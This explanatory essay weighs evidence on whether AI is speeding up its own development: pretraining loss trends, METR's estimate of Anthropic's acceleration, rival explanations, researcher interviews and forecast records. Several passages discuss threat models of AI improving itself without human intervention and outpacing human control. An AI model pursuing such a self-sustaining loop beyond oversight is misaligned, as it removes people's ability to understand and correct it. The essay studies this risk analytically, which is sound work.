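A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If the loss L is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity is $e^L$, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Pachocki released the figures, even though competitors would learn from them, because he wants companies to agree on limits that none would pass until they could understand and monitor their models better.

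*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each equal reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of the computation than the last.

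The sevenfold figure is large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Even an ordinary recovery can look enormous when compared with a rate close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, but nearly all of the gain came from later stages of training.

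The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the recovery without assuming that AI helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas people had accumulated, and then used chips it had been unable to use well. The months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for one or more larger training runs.

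The timing partly supports gw. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, which was released in February 2026, so OpenAI must have trained its base model before then. Any AI that helped design that training came from 2025, when agents could do much less research. AI may have contributed more to the later models, but the loss data alone can't show how much.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts that it is.

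Even if the break is real, it has not appeared in broader measures of what the models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published in December, that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts, so a model could get better at single predictions without improving as much at long reasoning.

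Capability can also improve without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also stresses that loss does not reflect this stage of training. OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its base models began to improve much faster in 2026, but weak evidence of why they did or how this affected overall capability.

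### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Besides AI assistance, the obvious possible cause of the acceleration is more computation, which explains much of the progress up to 2024. Steady growth in computation was already part of the old trend, so that growth would have had to speed up to cause the acceleration. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training computation and was confident that faster growth in them was not the cause. The public version does not rule out a contribution from more computing power for experiments, which would also raise research output without help from AI.

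Tuning to benchmarks could produce an acceleration if Anthropic had recently begun training its models for the kinds of task in the index. METR's second reading of the 1.4 figure suggests that Anthropic did this less than its competitors, but Anthropic could still have begun doing it more than before. METR has also seen rapid gains on its own exercises. This is only slight evidence against tuning, because those exercises are mostly well-specified tasks too.

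Model size is another possible explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, which had been its largest. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at about 5.8 points above the old trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about 1 point above the same trend. Those two results alone would suggest that Anthropic had jumped ahead by building a larger model and that its underlying pace had hardly changed.

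One can write the possibilities as a single equation. If $b$ is the old slope and $t$ is the time since the change, the gain in capability since then is

$$\Delta C = J + (b + d)\,t$$

where $J$ is a one-off jump and $d$ is a lasting increase in pace. METR's main estimate corresponds to no jump and a $d$ of $0.9b$. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well.

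Suppose the old slope was 15 points a year. After one year, METR's version gives a gain of 28.5 points. A slope 1.63 times the old one gives about 24.5, and a jump of 4 points makes up the difference. A single year of scores can hardly distinguish the two, but both include a lasting increase in pace. A jump with no such increase had been a defensible reading of the public models, but Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule it out. The size of the jump therefore affects the estimate of how much progress accelerated more than the conclusion that it did.

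The alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that its pseudonymous author was still adding to after METR's assessment. It suggests that Anthropic may have sped up because it got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten a year or so earlier. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its speed also roughly doubled. Both companies improved at a fairly constant rate before and after their own change. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

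Other data support the claim about 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures had sped up, and that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. A new training method can thus produce a lasting speedup about as large as the one METR measured, with little help from AI.

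Anthropic had released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company scaled up this kind of training much later. METR partly agrees about late 2025, since it thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration then. The dispute is over why progress was still fast in October 2026. Cotra says that METR's reasons for crediting AI then were among the redacted material. Readers can trust METR, whose staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but readers can't test the two explanations against each other.

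Industry-wide measures can also show acceleration simply because faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If two companies start with 90% and 10% of the revenue and grow threefold and tenfold a year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the next, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart of the best available model can likewise show acceleration when a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

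### Progress on tasks without a score

Salvaggio's objection about progress on verifiable tasks applies to all evidence of this kind. An index built from such tasks may rise even if the other abilities that self-improvement would need do not improve. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader ability uncertain.

According to METR's *Notes*, a smaller METR study found that about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers also cared about how it was written. The study dates from March 2026, and later models may do better.

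The objection limits what METR's figure can show, but the figure is still relevant because making training cheaper is itself a well-specified task, and progress on it helps developers build the next model. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to pretraining loss, because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning on checkable problems begins. But neither low loss nor a high AECI score shows that a model can choose a good research project.

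Counting discoveries is one way to measure progress outside benchmarks. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made such discoveries more frequent. Companies cannot easily tune their models to these records, because nobody designs benchmarks around discoveries that have yet to be made.

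Discovery rates also have weaknesses as a measure. The number of reported software flaws may double because twice as many agents are looking, even if each agent is no better than before. Publication dates can mislead too, as when OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October, after the study. Faster discovery in mathematics would show that AI had become more useful for research in general, but not that it had made the next AI system arrive sooner.

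### Telling a one-time acceleration from a compounding one

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI is the main cause, the pace could stay at the new level, or each generation of models could raise it again. The measurements so far fit both possibilities, because they compare one period before the change with one after.

dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. If the pace stays there, models will gain 14.5 points in the next six months and 29 in a year. If it doubles smoothly over the year, they will gain about 17 points in six months and 42 in a year. The difference after six months is less than 3 points, smaller than the amount by which Mythos Preview stood above its trend. After a year it is about 13 points, which would be hard to miss if the benchmarks could still measure models that capable. Kinniment and colleagues warn in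 the title of their November report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Progress could hold steady even while AI's contribution grew. On Cotra's argument, the uplift has to grow just to keep progress at its new speed, because the easy discoveries run out faster. Progress could also speed up just because companies added chips or staff, whereas a self-sustaining loop requires returns to research effort above the threshold ($r > 1$ in the simple growth model). To tell whether the loop sustains itself, outsiders would need quarterly records of algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers, and the computing power used for training, experiments and AI researchers. They could then estimate how much further improvement each gain in AI's research ability produced when the outside inputs were held constant.

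The order of events would also help show whether better models cause faster research. If they do, the pace should rise some months after researchers get access to a much better model, since they need time to use it and then to train a successor. If the pace rises first, something else is responsible. A company could test this directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a new model a few months before the others, with the same computing power for all. It would have to judge the teams by how much their methods improved a model trained at a fixed cost, because the amount of code they wrote would mostly show how much they had used the AI.

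## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Some of the people who build AI systems can see records, available to few outsiders, that would show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Other people study AI progress closely enough to make detailed forecasts. The expectations of both groups are evidence, though weaker than measurement, because experts can share the same mistakes and nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, which have never happened. Their shorter-range forecasts are easier to judge because many of the outcomes are now known.

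### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. They deliberately included people with contrarian views.

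Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Neither worry requires an intelligence explosion, because a steady doubling of the pace could be too fast for regulators to keep up.

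The interviews can't show how many AI researchers in general share this view, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus. People who worry about automated research are probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. If they were three times as likely as others to accept an invitation, 80% of the interviewees could be worried even if only 57% of the people invited were.

Participants largely agreed about the early stages, and 17 expected AI to get better at programming first and then gradually take over research. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. Scepticism about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, though only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI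 could recursively improve itself. The standard questions didn't ask for a date, so the study has no median forecast.

The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. This definition combines a closed loop with accelerating progress, so a researcher who expected progress to accelerate while people stayed in charge would have had reason to call themselves a sceptic.

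### METR's forecasting pilot

METR (2025) asked for probabilities in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The main question was whether growth in effective compute would become three times as fast. More exactly, it asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew by a factor of $g$ a year in the earlier period, the new yearly factor, $G$, must satisfy

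$$G^2 \ge g^6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \ge g^3$$

If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups therefore thought that AI could become very good at research without tripling the pace of progress. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

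The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they supposed a threefold acceleration. These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't settle the main question either, because it covers one company, a shorter period and a different baseline.

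### Clark and Ball on what AI will automate

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, makes a more specific prediction. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance at about 60% that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. For 2027 he says 30%. He bases this on public evidence:

- Models have improved quickly at the component skills. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
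- Most AI research is incremental engineering that rarely requires a radical new idea, as Anthropic also argues.
- Companies and investors are putting enormous sums into automating the work.

His main doubt is about AI's creativity, which is why he doesn't expect full automation in 2027. His best examples of original work by AI were modest when he wrote. In one, mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence of originality, at least where a computer can check the result.

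PostTrainBench, the benchmark closest to what Clark is predicting, gives his forecast less support. It tests how well agents can raise small language models' scores by training them further. By April 2026, models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people. Clark's forecast also covers only whether AI can automate its own development, not whether progress would then speed up. If this automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark thinks that will show a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

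Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expects companies to automate routine research before the work of their best researchers. In his early 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for small gains in efficiency and 200 investigate entirely new approaches. In this example, AI can soon do much of the work of the 800, because most of it is software engineering. AI is poor at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but it can give the other 200 many junior assistants to test their ideas. People would still argue over which projects get the chips.

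Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers make AI about four times as efficient each year. With automation, he suggests, the yearly gain might be 4.8-fold, 8-fold or even 40-fold, though he thinks 40-fold unlikely. These figures look further apart than they are, because efficiency gains multiply. A 40-fold yearly gain means that efficiency grows

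$$\frac{\log 40}{\log 4} \approx 2.7$$

times as fast as before, and an 8-fold gain means 1.5 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra's reading of METR's November result, that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, would correspond to yearly gains of 16-fold to 64-fold from Ball's starting point. If she is right, the outcome Ball considered unlikely may be close to what happened at Anthropic within the year. A more cautious reading of the same result gives his 8-fold case.

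### Faster research and slower institutions

Even if AI research accelerates rapidly, the rest of the world might change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them.

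One group of researchers takes recursive self-improvement seriously and plans regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. They distrust most existing forecasts of recursive self-improvement because the forecasts rely on verifiable tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. Two of them worked on the study in which human graders found agents' papers on unpublished NeurIPS questions unacceptable.

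Their main claim is about the effects of AI, so it is compatible with Clark's forecast. An AI company needs no permission from slow institutions to automate its own research, so it could do so long before hospitals or courts had adapted to the models it already sold. Their position is therefore more reassuring about sudden economic upheaval than about loss of control. Slow institutions could even increase the risk of losing control if they were also slow to impose safeguards.

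### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months generally took between 6 and 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar error by its expert panel. Cotra reported in March that one of her January forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

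| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 (median) | Score on a test of very hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
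| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours in February, at least 16 in April |

Large surveys can also be unstable. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. A year earlier, the date was 2164. A 48-year shift in one year shows that these dates are less precise than they look, so the surveys are better evidence of the direction in which opinion is moving than of when anything will happen.

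Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. AI's contribution to research was also behind the scenario's schedule.

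People have also overestimated how useful AI is in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory tasks in biology. The median forecast was a 27% improvement, and the actual improvement was 5%. Superforecasters forecast the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. The experts who predicted the results of METR's 2025 programming trial also wrongly expected AI to save a great deal of time. Naam calculates that the task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, at the same 80% success rate.

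This record suggests that forecasters should raise the usual estimates of future test scores but be slower to infer from a high score that AI will be equally helpful at work.

### The surprise of November 2026

METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. They use a mathematical model of AI progress, with settings that reflect each person's views. Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

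They then calculated that METR's result implied a factor of about 1.7, if about 80% of the acceleration was credited to AI. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI would be good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. He and his colleagues now all expect this in 2027, if companies don't deliberately slow down.

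The measurement contradicts the model badly, and either may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's part at about 1.24 if its share was still 80%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, which is some reason to be cautious about their new date. However, several of their simpler methods also give late 2027 or 2028, including one that assumes progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further.

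Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the METR result is strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. In his view, the result counts against only the most severe compute bottleneck, and a milder one could still limit the acceleration to several times today's pace. He concludes that "it could still go either way".

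He adds that the result matters even if AI did not cause the faster progress. In that case, unless companies added staff or chips unusually fast, each unit of research effort must have produced more improvement than before. Those higher returns would also make a future self-improvement loop stronger, as long as they lasted.

### Bias inside and outside the companies

Company staff have the best view of what the newest models can do. One interview participant who used to work at a leading AI company attributed insiders' confidence to having watched one objection after another turn out to be false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Clark was promoting an Anthropic research agenda alongside his forecast, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls that agenda partly "a positioning play", because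 Anthropic has built its brand on responsibility.

Companies can also choose what counts as meeting a target. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had done so. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Meeting the first target is progress, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI will meet the second, which would require much more judgement.

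Academics have fewer reasons to promote the technology, but they face other pressures. Several told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and one said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot". Independent forecasters and critics may also be reluctant to abandon positions they are known for. Outsiders also have much less information than people inside the companies. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the METR assessment. This difference in information may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for internal use.

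Todd's results suggest discounting company leaders' predictions by some months rather than ignoring them. The results are less useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion will follow automation, because no forecast of that has yet been tested against an outcome.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views somewhat independently. If the errors of $n$ experts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

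$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. With 25 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two. The correlation among forecasters in November 2026 was probably high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many people revising their expectations in response to METR's report, Paul Christiano among them, although many sceptics remained. If the estimate for Anthropic is too high, most of the revised forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

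Widespread concern is still a good reason to investigate. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that nobody should dismiss imminent self-improvement and superintelligence as the talk of charlatans, partly because well-informed people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously. But their agreement can't show whether returns to research effort exceed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, or how soon a chip shortage would slow it, because the answers depend on facts that most of the experts have never seen.

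Agreement between people with opposing incentives is more informative. Clark, who works for an AI company, and Kapoor and colleagues, who are known for criticising the industry's claims, both think AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees, including optimists and sceptics, drew a similar distinction. Some expected more training to close the gap, while others thought models tend to learn what is typical in their data and would miss the rare idea that matters most.
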